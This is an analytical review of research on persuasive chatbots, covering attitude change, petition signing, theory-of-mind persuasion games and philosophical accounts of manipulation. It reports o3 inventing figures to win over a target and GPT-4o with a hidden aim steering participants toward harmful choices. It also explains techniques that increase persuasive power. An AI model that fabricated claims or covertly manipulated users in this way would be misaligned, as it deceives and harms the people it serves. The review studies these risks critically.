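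The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Chatbots that tried to show that other people agreed made almost three times as many claims as those with the basic prompt, but were slightly less persuasive. Presumably claims about what most people think are less persuasive than claims about the issue.

Models free to choose among techniques came second here, although the facts prompt's technique was among their options. They made only about half as many claims as models with the facts prompt, so they didn't reliably pick what worked best. For petitions, a poor choice matters less because no technique is far ahead of the others.

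The same experiments also tested a more explicit way of choosing replies, in which one model wrote at least 12 candidates at each turn and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The tuition-fee chatbot's search was similar but also simulated the rest of the conversation. Choosing among candidates added 2.3 points for openly available Llama models, which had a baseline effect of 7.3, but only 0.6 points for commercial models, which had a baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' candidates may have been too alike for the choice to make much difference.

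The extra facts also came with more errors. For one version of GPT-4o, an automated fact-checker rated 62% of claims as accurate under the facts prompt and 78% under the other prompts. But the errors don't seem to have made the facts prompt persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary facts prompt.

The voting experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. Their models relied on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. Some of this evidence was inaccurate, and in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

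A later American study casts some doubt on whether the facts prompt works better than a plain instruction to persuade. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four models one or the other. In their first experiment, with 12,988 participants, the facts prompt raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 19.6 pp, and the plain prompt by 21.0 pp. The facts prompt raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.9 pp, and the plain prompt by 13.3 pp.

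The effect of the facts prompt varied by model, which the averages don't show. With this prompt, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 pp, while the effects of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 rose by 0.7 to 1.8 pp. These gains are small enough to be due to chance. An operator can't assume that a prompt that works well with one model will work with another.

### The AI at human speed

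Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the role of facts by comparing AI with elite debaters. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In one version of the experiment, the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per message and delayed its replies by 92 seconds to roughly match the debaters.

At its normal speed, the AI changed attitudes by 4.1 points more than debaters coached by the researchers did. When its speed was limited, the difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of factual claims fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

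Participants also rated the limited AI 11.8 points lower, out of 100, on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only about half as much, and they found the AI more human. The conversations had almost as many turns as before (6.4 versus 6.5), so the AI did not lose its lead because people left early.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far attitudes changed, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The number of claims also predicted attitude change better than the number of words did.

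This is strong evidence that the AI's lead depends on how much it can write, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves cause it, because the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims at the same time. A long reply that arrives all at once may also give the reader less chance to think of objections.

The debaters' own figures also suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised their average by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a new average of fewer than five. The limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims seem to have been more persuasive individually, perhaps because they chose better ones or explained them better.

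Even if claims do cause attitude change, the experiments don't show how. Each claim might add a little to the effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

### Why a changed mind may not produce a signature

The petition experiments measured both attitudes and signatures, and the prompts ranked differently on each. In September 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the issue-facts prompt with prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. Issue facts raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random prompts. But issue facts raised signing by about 12 percentage points, and the random prompts raised it by about 13.

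The researchers then asked whether the conditions that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of prompt, and 0.18 across the eight techniques in the second.

How much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second), but weakly and negatively with signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

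But both experiments tested too few conditions to rule out a link between attitudes and signing. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment, which had 15 conditions, and −0.60 to 0.79 in the second, which had eight techniques. The true correlation could therefore be moderate in the first experiment and even strong in the second.

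Random variation also pushes such correlations toward zero. The first experiment had about 430 people in each condition, so chance could shift the gap in signing between two conditions by up to about 7 percentage points. If the real gaps were smaller than this, the ranking by signatures would be mostly noise. The result about learning is firmer, because the 95% range for its correlation with signing across the 15 conditions is about −0.6 to 0.4, well below the 0.87 for attitudes.

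These correlations compare conditions, not people. They don't show that changing one person's mind has no effect on whether that person signs.

Part of the explanation is that, in the overall results, attitudes moved mainly among the unconvinced, while signing rose mainly among those already sympathetic. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this pattern didn't arise only because supporters had no room left on the attitude scale.

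They conclude that changing minds and prompting action work through different mechanisms. There may be a simpler explanation, based on the sums in Koit and Õim's model. Suppose an opponent of a petition has 5 points for signing and 14 against. A conversation full of new facts adds 6 points in favour, so the opponent becomes much more favourable but still doesn't sign, because 11 is less than 14. A sympathiser who starts with 14 points on each side needs only one more to sign. The same mechanism, adding points, could therefore mainly change an attitude in one conversation and mainly produce a signature in another.

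The split between attitudes and action is therefore not enough to show that the mechanisms differ, although they may. A better test would compare the techniques among people who start out equally close to signing.

### Facts about what a gift achieves

Issue facts ranked last, but this does not conflict with the donation experiment, in which the AI used facts and raised more than professional canvassers. The donation prompt asked for impact facts, which connect the action to a result. Learning what a small gift pays for, for example, gives someone a reason to make one. A count of factual claims does not distinguish impact facts from issue facts, such as how many children are hungry, which make the problem seem more serious.

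Hackenburg and colleagues tested only the impact-facts prompt when asking for donations, so their experiment can't show that impact facts are the best way to raise money. In the petition experiment, impact facts ranked in the middle, along with three other techniques. The researchers also didn't slow the AI down when it asked for donations, so it is unknown whether its lead over the canvassers would have disappeared at human speed, as its lead over the debaters did.

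The donors rated both the AI and the canvassers on the seven experiences from the petition study, and the AI scored higher on all of them. The gaps were largest for planning (15.0 points) and small commitments (12.6 points). The gap for impact facts was smaller (10.3 points), even though the prompt had asked for them.

The model may have added other techniques without being told to, which would make the donation experiment closer to a test of a combination than its single prompt suggests. But Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who felt convinced may have rated their partner higher on everything. Counting the techniques used in the conversations would help settle the question.

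### Comparison with enticing, persuading and threatening

Of the techniques in the petition study, impact facts are the closest to one of Koit and Õim's tactics, persuading, because both stress the usefulness of D. Issue facts fit less well, because they make B's goal seem more important without showing that D serves it. Someone can learn a lot about the suffering of mother pigs and still doubt that a signature will help the pigs. This may be why issue facts did worst.

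Enticing and the emotion technique both appeal to feelings, but enticing means promising that D will be pleasant, while the emotion prompt makes B upset about how things are now. The model could represent that distress only indirectly, for instance by counting relief at having acted as a pleasant consequence of signing.

Regret, like threatening, draws attention to what happens if B refuses. But the penalty comes from B's own conscience, so it isn't a punishment under the model. None of the eight prompts instructed the chatbot to threaten anyone or to stress a duty imposed by someone else, so the experiment provides no evidence about the threatening tactic or the MUST procedure it is meant to start.

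The model doesn't really include planning, small commitments or identity labels. It ends when B decides to do D, and planning is useful mainly after that. The gap between deciding and acting can be large, as it was in Wang and colleagues' study of donations.

It is a little odd that planning did so well with petitions, because participants could sign within minutes and had little time to forget or put it off. Planning might help more with a later action, such as voting the following week, but the experiment didn't test this.

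Small commitments work by making a refusal seem inconsistent with what B has already said. Suppose B tells the chatbot that trees matter, and then that more people should protect them. In Koit and Õim's model, neither statement changes B's weights, so B is no more likely to sign. An identity label, which describes B, is also hard to represent because the nine weights describe the action.

The model therefore lacks the two best single techniques, planning and small commitments. Their lead is too small to show that the model leaves out the most important ways of moving people to act, since impact facts also worked and fit the model well. A designer could add a planning step after B agrees without changing the reasoning procedures. Small commitments would take more work, because each statement B makes would have to change the weights for B's next decision.

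## Does a persuader need a model of the other person's mind?

An operator can tell a chatbot to stress impact facts or build up small commitments without knowing anything about the user. Koit and Õim's program needs a model of its partner, because it chooses arguments by running a reasoning procedure on that model. This design is based on the premise that persuaders can steer someone's reasoning only if they can predict it. In the call about gingersnaps, however, the mother persuaded her son even though she was wrong about how he was reasoning.

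Psychologists call the ability to explain and predict behaviour from beliefs and desires "theory of mind". In many tests of it, the test-taker only watches and predicts, for example, that a girl will look for a marble where she left it. A persuader also has to find out what the other person believes and wants, and choose words that will change what that person does. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, call this ability "planning theory of mind". They used a game to test it in people and in o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that is no longer current.

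### A game of selective disclosure

The persuader has eight messages to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or doesn't affect three things, such as a school's budget, its students' choice of meals and animal welfare. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things.

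The table is a made-up example that follows these rules. The target likes all three things, so each increase adds 1 point and each decrease subtracts 1. An effect the target doesn't know about counts as 0. The persuader wants the target to choose menu 1.

| Proposal | Budget | Choice | Animal welfare | Total at the start | After two disclosures | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
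| Menu 1 | +1 (unknown) | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Menu 2 | +1 (unknown) | 0 | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Menu 3 | 0 | +1 | −1 (unknown) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring menu 3. To win, the persuader has to reveal both that menu 1 helps the budget and that menu 3 is bad for animals. Either fact alone only produces a tie, and a strictly rational target in this game keeps its earlier choice when there is a tie. A persuader who reveals everything also loses, because the target then learns that menu 2 is best.

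Which facts the persuader should disclose depends on the target's values. If this target disliked animal welfare, learning that menu 3 is bad for animals would raise that menu's total from 1 to 2. Moore and colleagues showed the persuader what the target knew and valued in one condition and hid it in the other, where the persuader had to ask or guess.

A persuader who reveals facts at random rarely succeeds. Of the nine facts, two help the persuader, two spoil the plan and five make no difference. If the persuader makes six random disclosures, possibly repeating some, the chance of avoiding both harmful facts is (7/9)⁶ = 0.22. Given that, the chance of revealing both helpful facts is 1 − 2(6/7)⁶ + (5/7)⁶ = 0.34. The overall chance of success is therefore about 7.5%, and no other number of random disclosures does better.

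### From a rational bot to real people

Moore and colleagues ran the game with three kinds of target. One was a bot that followed the arithmetic exactly. It answered questions about its information and preferences, but volunteered nothing and ignored rhetoric. In a role-play experiment, people took the bot's place with assigned values and could earn a bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the last experiment, people followed their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

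| Target | Persuader | Success with knowledge and values hidden | Success with them shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the bot, o3 was very good at choosing facts when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but did no better than chance when it couldn't. Human persuaders did moderately well on average in both cases, though some never won a game and a few won every one.

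The number of questions helps explain o3's failure. When the information was hidden, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about what the bot knew or valued and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. In the example above, a persuader who reveals that many facts will probably mention the advantages of menu 2.

This weakness mattered much less against people. In the role-play experiment, o3 made only 0.4 enquiries per game when the information was hidden, yet won 51% of games. In both experiments with human targets, its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the information was shown.

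Comparing the last two columns bears most directly on Koit and Õim's premise. If a persuader needs a good partner model, providing one should help. It clearly helped o3 against the bot. In the role-play experiment, o3 gained 15 percentage points and people gained about 1, but neither gain was significant. With targets who followed their own values, o3 gained 51 points to reach 94%, but that figure comes from just 18 games.

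So few games remained because Moore and colleagues excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the values from the survey, which removed 65 of the 83 games that o3 played with the information shown. When they put such games back in, o3's gain from seeing the target's knowledge and values was no longer significant. Its lead over human persuaders remained significant when the information was shown and became significant when it was hidden. The evidence that o3 was more persuasive than humans is therefore stronger than the evidence that it needed this information to be so.

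### How o3 won without asking

Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen after reading each conversation with a human target. In the role-play experiment, when the information was hidden, o3 persuaded 51% of the people, but its disclosures would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games. Human persuaders won over 34% of the people, and their disclosures would also have persuaded the bot in 2% of games. Most of the success therefore came from something other than revealing the right combination of facts.

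One explanation is that people are more cooperative than the bot. They may say what they care about before anyone asks and break ties in the persuader's favour. In the example, revealing only that menu 1 helps the budget leaves menus 1 and 3 tied. The bot stays with menu 3, but a person might switch to menu 1 because the persuader seems to want it.

Going along with the persuader wasn't necessarily a mistake. Judged by the assigned values and all the facts, targets in the role-play experiment chose better than the bot would have in 19% of games, and virtually never chose worse. This is possible because menu 1 is worth more to the target than menu 3, though less than menu 2.

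Persuaders could also change how much the target cared about something, or add reasons that weren't in the game. In one published conversation about ocean energy, o3 told a target that a proposal's turbines would raise local biodiversity by more than 20% and that 2% of power sales would go to local towns. The game gave persuaders only the direction of each effect, so o3 made these figures up. The target asked several interested questions and chose o3's proposal. Some of o3's advantage over human persuaders may come from such inventions, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of its other methods.

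Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding the conversation with information, which would fit the earlier finding that chatbots that make more factual claims change attitudes more. But their supplementary analysis gives this explanation little support. In the role-play experiment, the number of facts a persuader revealed was not significantly associated with success, and longer messages were associated with less success once the analysis controlled for who was persuading. However, the count covers only facts from the game, so it would miss the invented ones.

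### Does failing the game show a missing ability?

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning theory of mind. They suspect it relies on associations between situations and successful arguments, while people can also reason about the beliefs and desires that cause a choice. They acknowledge other possible explanations, including trouble with planning several steps ahead and a poor fit between o3's cooperative style and a bot that volunteers no information.

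An earlier round of the research suggests that at least part of the problem was not knowing that asking questions helps. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview, a predecessor of o3. It won about 20% of games when the target's knowledge and values were hidden. It won 60% when the researchers included an example of a well-played game in its instructions, and 80% when they replaced free conversation with a fixed set of moves, such as asking about a value or revealing a fact. A simple hint that it might ask questions didn't help.

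These variants had only 20 games each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a model that wins 80% of games after being offered "ask" as a move can evidently use the answers. Its weakness seems to be in deciding to ask for information, which a designer could address with training or a separate program. Weaker models didn't improve even when they asked more, so deciding to ask wasn't their only problem.

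### Persuaders that infer beliefs and desires

Han, Liu and You (2025) tried to build the missing step into the persuader. In *ToMAP*, they added two components to small language models. One lists three objections that the listener might have, and the other reads the conversation and estimates how strongly the listener agrees with each. The persuader receives these estimates before every turn. ToMAP resembles Koit and Õim's partner model, but it estimates agreement with claims instead of weights for aspects of an action.

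Han and colleagues then trained the persuader by reinforcement learning, rewarding arguments that moved the listener toward the claim. The listeners were also language models. The table gives the results for one small persuader, Qwen2.5-3B, arguing with the same listener used in its training. The figures are averages over three collections of topics, in points out of 100.

| Version of the persuader | Change in the listener's agreement |
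|---|---|
| No extra training | 8.4 |
| Given both components but no training | 8.2 |
| Trained without either component | 14.7 |
| Trained with the list of objections only | 11.9 |
| Trained with objections and estimated agreement | 19.2 |
| Trained with objections and the listener's actual answers | 19.4 |

Information about the listener helped this model only after the model was trained to use it. After training, estimates worked almost as well as the listener's real answers. Providing only the list of objections worked worse than providing no list, perhaps because the list alone doesn't show which objections matter, so the persuader spends time on the wrong ones.

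The advantage also depended on the listener. Against listeners based on Llama 3.1, the same persuader did slightly worse with the two components than with training alone. A method that works on language models also may not work on people. Han and colleagues had people read 100 of the conversations and judge the listener's final attitude. Their judgments matched the listener's own report 78% of the time. This shows that people can recognise when a model says it is convinced, but it doesn't test whether the same arguments would convince people.

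*Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same belief-desire-intention model as Koit and Õim but applies it in reverse. The system summarises what the user seems to intend, then infers whether the user is unwilling, hesitant or willing, and then the beliefs behind this. It then chooses one of nine techniques, such as a logical appeal or a personal story. At each step it looks up similar moments in 404 annotated conversations.

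Suppose a user says they aren't sure that a course is relevant to their job. The language model alone gives a probability of 0.3 to unwilling, 0.5 to hesitant and 0.2 to willing. Of the five most similar moments in the collection, annotators labelled four as unwilling and one as hesitant, which gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The system averages the two sets and gets 0.55, 0.35 and 0.1, so it treats the user as unwilling.

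With this method, the small model Qwen3-8B identified the user's willingness in 72.8% of cases, up from 50.4%. GPT-5 scored 71.6% without it. Qwen3-8B was less accurate on beliefs, scoring 54.6% even with the method. It predicted the persuader's next technique 39.8% of the time, but this measures how often it matched what the persuader did in the annotated conversation, whether or not that was a good choice.

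Ma and colleagues also tested the system in live conversations with six volunteers, who played the person being persuaded. Five graduate students then compared the replies and judged the system more persuasive than GPT-5 in 42.8% of comparisons and less persuasive in 26.3%. The test suggests that inferring mental states produces replies that look more persuasive to a reader, but nobody measured whether the volunteers changed their minds or took any action afterwards.

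### Tailoring arguments to personal data

A persuader can also have information about B, such as age, political party or personality, before B says anything. Research on this has had mixed results. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran debates in which some opponents had anonymised personal information about the participant. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had this information. But measuring how much the information helped requires comparing GPT-4's persuasiveness with and without it, which a comparison with human debaters doesn't do.

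Large political experiments have found little or no benefit from tailoring messages to each person. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine personal attributes of each reader, and that its tailored messages were on average no more effective than one well-written message for everybody. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested three methods of personalisation: telling the model the user's initial attitude, training it further on personalised conversations, and using a second model to pick the message most likely to persuade that user. The gains were comparatively small.

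Jones and Bergen (2024) suggest in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that psychological data may work better than demographic data, but they consider it too early to conclude this because the studies differ in many other ways. Rogiers and colleagues describe an experiment in which messages that ChatGPT adapted to people's psychological profiles were generally more persuasive than generic ones, even when readers knew that an AI had written them. The benefit varied by trait and subject.

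In an experiment reported in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data (53%) and in 12 of 46 without it (26%).

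The difference is large, but the signals may not have caused it. Whenever the chatbot received the data, its prompt also included instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It then asked fewer questions (68% of its replies contained question marks, down from 92%), so it may simply have argued more directly. Wei and colleagues could test this by keeping the instructions but giving the chatbot another person's heart rate.

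### When a partner model should help

Understanding B may still matter even though personal data produces only small gains. A chatbot without a profile can use B's replies to answer B's actual objections. Those replies usually reveal more about B's view of a petition than B's age does. An experiment that adds B's age and party to the prompt measures only what these details contribute beyond the conversation.

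Tailoring also adds little when extra arguments do no harm. Suppose half of a charity's audience cares mainly about children's health and the other half about schooling. A chatbot that doesn't know which group a user is in can mention both, and the user can ignore the one they don't care about. Mentioning everything doesn't work in Moore and colleagues' game, because one fact too many can permanently prevent the persuader from winning the target over.

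A partner model should therefore matter most when B's values are hidden and an argument that attracts one person puts another off. Telling a colleague that a job in another city comes with more responsibility may make it more or less appealing, depending on what the colleague wants. A mistake also does more damage if B is resistant. The bot in the game was an extreme case because it volunteered nothing and wasn't swayed by confidence or friendliness. Moore and colleagues expect human persuaders to do better than models like o3 with people who think arguments through carefully, but they haven't tested this.

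A model of the listener probably also helps in long relationships, because the persuader has more time to learn about the listener and runs out of general arguments. When Han and colleagues extended their conversations to ten turns, the persuader trained without information about the listener stopped making progress after about three. The version with both components kept gaining and finished 10.6 points ahead. However, both sides were language models, and ten turns is a short acquaintance. To test this with people, researchers could give two groups the same assistant for several months, erase its memory of one group each day, and then have it ask everyone to take the same action.

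## When does influencing someone's reasoning become manipulation?

A persuader who knows what B believes and wants can use that knowledge to answer B's concerns or to exploit B's weaknesses. Koit and Õim write in *A computational model of argumentation in agreement negotiation processes* that influencing someone's reasoning depends on "the selective manipulation of the partner's wishes, emotions, assessments, beliefs". They seem to use "manipulation" in the broad sense of steering, as a pilot manipulates a plane's controls. In everyday speech the word is usually a criticism, and philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative in that sense.

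### Four accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do something and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk or play on her fears. People commonly call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to find one feature they share.

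One idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, but a definition that required it to do so completely would exclude every tactic on the list. The clearest case that would fit is a subliminal message that made someone buy a drink without thinking about it, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. Irving's tactics don't work this way. If Tonya gives in because she feels guilty, she has probably thought about whom she would disappoint.

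The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. As *Interpersonal Manipulation* summarises his account, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms for belief, desire or emotion. Iago, for example, stirs up a jealousy he knows Othello has no reason to feel. The account covers both lies and misplaced emotions, and it explains why the same words can be manipulative from one speaker and sincere from another. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it the most influential account but rejects it. The account is also hard to apply to software, since a program may have no view about what anyone ought to believe or feel.

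*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person makes decisions. It mentions a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements. If a company did use it that way, a teenager would see the advertisement but might not realise why it had appeared at that moment.

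One objection to the view that manipulation is hidden influence is that guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually failed attempts to hide an influence, and argue that people can take an influence into account once they notice it. This reply doesn't work well for nagging, because someone may know exactly what the nagger is doing and give in to make them stop.

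Nagging fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure, in which the manipulator imposes a penalty for refusing that is too mild to count as coercion. Sulking and emotional blackmail also fit. But this account leaves out flattery and lies, which need not involve any penalty for refusing. No single account covers all the clear cases, and a minority of philosophers doubt that manipulation has a general definition.

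### Definitions for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes a definition of manipulation that researchers can apply to software, based on four factors: whether a system has an incentive to influence people, whether it does so intentionally, whether the influence is covert, and whether it causes harm. For example, a recommender system may have an incentive to make its users more predictable because this can help keep them engaged.

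Intent is probably the hardest of the four to apply to a machine. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition under which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, so it doesn't have to think as a human does. Koit and Õim's program meets this definition because it picks sentences that it predicts will turn a no into a yes. The tuition-fee chatbot that searched through possible conversations also meets it. The version that chose its replies at random does not, although both versions used the same arguments. A user who received the same misleading reply from either version would have little reason to care whether the chatbot had planned it.

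Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, separate the way a system influences someone from the result. Their study, from Google DeepMind, builds on a 2024 framework by El-Sayed and colleagues. In their terms, manipulation always causes "process harm", because it undermines a person's ability to think a decision through. It causes "outcome harm" only if it changes what the person believes or does, and the change is against the person's own interests. To measure the process, they look for eight cues from the earlier framework:

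- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The list is practical because people can check a transcript for most of these cues without knowing the intent behind the system's replies. But a cue doesn't prove manipulation. A doctor who tells a smoker about lung cancer appeals to fear, and that fear may be justified.

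### Praise, a hint and a fact about cost

Three replies from the Estonian program show how much it matters which account of manipulation we use. In one conversation about the Venice trip, the user asks "Why me?" and the program answers, "You look very smart, this is important for making contracts." The conversation is typed, so the program can't see her. It took the compliment from a file and could have given it to anyone.

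In another conversation, the user says the trip doesn't interest them, and the program replies that many people would like the user's job. In a third, the user complains that the trip is too intense, and the program replies that the company will pay all expenses. The table applies the four accounts to these replies as if a real employer had sent them.

| Reply | Bypasses reason | Trickery | Hidden influence | Pressure |
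|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user looks very smart | No | Yes, if the employer has no basis for it | Only if the user misses the flattery | No |
| Many people want the user's job | No | Only if it is false or exaggerated | No, because the user has to understand the hint | Yes |
| The company will pay all expenses | No | Only if it is false | Only if it is false | No |

Each of the three replies gives the user something to think about, so none of them bypasses reason. Even the compliment comes with the argument that looking smart helps when making contracts. The reply about expenses is the least troubling if it is true, although it doesn't answer the complaint that the trip is too intense.

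The encyclopedia quotes Alan Strudler, who describes manipulation as changing someone's behaviour by a route that works "only because the person is unaware" of it. This suggests a simple test, which is whether a reply would still work if the user knew everything the persuader knows about it. The compliment loses most of its force once the user learns that the program would say it to anyone, while a true statement about expenses remains as good a reason as before.

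This test doesn't catch the hint about the user's job, because the hint works better the more clearly the user understands it. So a designer who wants to exclude manipulation in the broad sense needs a separate rule for pressure.

### Are threats manipulation or coercion?

Guerini and Castelfranchi treat threats as a form of persuasion in *Promises and Threats in Persuasion* (2006), a CMNA workshop paper. They argue that, apart from physical force and conditioned responses, the only way to make people act is to change their beliefs. A threat does this by attaching a new consequence that the speaker controls to an action. They call such consequences "artificial", in contrast to the natural consequences that people point out in ordinary arguments.

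In their example, a schoolmate tells a child that the child's mother will take the child to the cinema if the homework gets finished. The schoolmate is only giving information. If the mother says she will arrange the trip once the homework is done, she is making a promise, because she controls the reward.

The same distinction applies to one of the program's replies, "Refusing will be harmful for your reputation." This is a threat if it comes from a boss who intends to tell others about the refusal, but a warning, and possibly a kind one, if it comes from a friend who knows how the office works. Koit and Õim's model counts both as threatening because it records the size of a punishment but not who controls it.

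Guerini and Castelfranchi also argue that every promise meant to influence someone contains a threat, and every such threat contains a promise. "If you go, I will pay you a bonus" implies "if you don't go, I won't". The deeper difference is between gains and losses, as the first Venice user's weights show. Without any punishment, the trip has 10 points for it and 14 against, so going would leave the user 4 points worse off than refusing.

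- If the employer threatens a punishment of 6, refusing costs 6 points and going costs 4. The user goes and is 4 points worse off.
- If the employer offers a bonus worth 5, refusing costs nothing and going brings a gain of 1. The user goes and is 1 point better off.

The program predicts a yes in both cases, but only the threat takes away the user's option of refusing without a penalty.

Whether the threat is also coercion depends on its severity. Susser and colleagues define coercion as limiting someone's options so that only one rational course remains. By that definition, every successful argument in Koit and Õim's model would be coercive, since B always does whatever the totals favour, and even a truthful remark about beautiful scenery can tip them. A better test is how bad the speaker has made the alternative. Losing a job may leave someone with no real choice, while a boss's disappointment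 usually doesn't. The model counts both on the same scale and has no threshold at which pressure becomes coercion.

An open threat is therefore better described as pressure or, if severe enough, coercion. If the speaker is bluffing, it is also manipulation in the narrower sense of trickery. Guerini and Castelfranchi point out that a threat doesn't have to be sincere to work, as long as the listener believes the speaker has the power to carry it out. The Estonian program had no power over anyone's job, but its volunteers knew they were testing software. A chatbot that made the same threat to a real employee without the employer's authority would be deceiving that person as well as pressuring them.

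### Arguments that count whether or not they are true

Koit and Õim's program cannot check whether its arguments are true, because it stores weights for its sentences but not whether they are true. In the enticing conversation that Koit and Õim published in 2000, the program says that the company will pay all the user's expenses. In the threatening conversation about the same trip, it says, "If you have money you can travel by plane", which suggests that the user will have to pay. For either sentence, the program takes one point off the unpleasantness of the trip.

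If a user objects that the company never pays expenses, the program corrects only its partner model, and the false sentence stays in the file for the next user. A programmer could prevent this by checking the whole file once. That isn't possible with a large language model, which writes new claims in every conversation.

Users are not a reliable check on a system's accuracy. In the experiments that compared AI with expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). People who heard more claims, whether accurate or inaccurate, felt that they had learned more. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with attitude change.

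People might still notice a blatant lie despite the low correlation. Many of the inaccurate claims may have been small errors, such as a slightly wrong percentage, which people may not call lying. The link with attitude change is also only a correlation, so it doesn't show that replacing a true claim with a false one would change attitudes just as much.

As noted earlier, a model told to use made-up information was no more persuasive than one given the ordinary facts prompt. A persuader seems to gain little by lying and lose little by being careless with facts, so operators who care only about persuasion may have little reason to pay for fact-checking. Accuracy is possible, since some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

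Definitions based on intent don't cover careless errors. If a chatbot gives a wrong figure with no intent to deceive, it hasn't tricked the user in Noggle's sense, but the user ends up with the same false belief that a lie would have produced.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

A chatbot can also mislead people about what it is trying to achieve. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems, such as which fitness tracker to choose or how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, which included a product that probably didn't exist and a cheap device with an expensive subscription.

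Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three versions of GPT-4o. One was a neutral assistant, another had the hidden aim of steering participants toward a particular harmful option, and the third had the same aim and a list of manipulative tactics from psychology.

| Result | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
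| Money: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Money: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

The study's abstract gives slightly different figures for the first row, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the hidden aim. Either way, the chatbots with a hidden aim led about twice as many people to harmful financial choices. The list of tactics didn't increase these switches, and more people became suspicious. Most participants still found the manipulative chatbots helpful.

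In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o manipulated people even without a list of tactics, but its instructions went beyond a hidden commercial objective. They told it to reason about the user's beliefs and emotions, consider the vulnerabilities that came with the user's personality, and then choose a strategy. It also earned 100 points for success and none if the user picked the best option. The experiment therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that a hidden objective alone is enough to cause harm.

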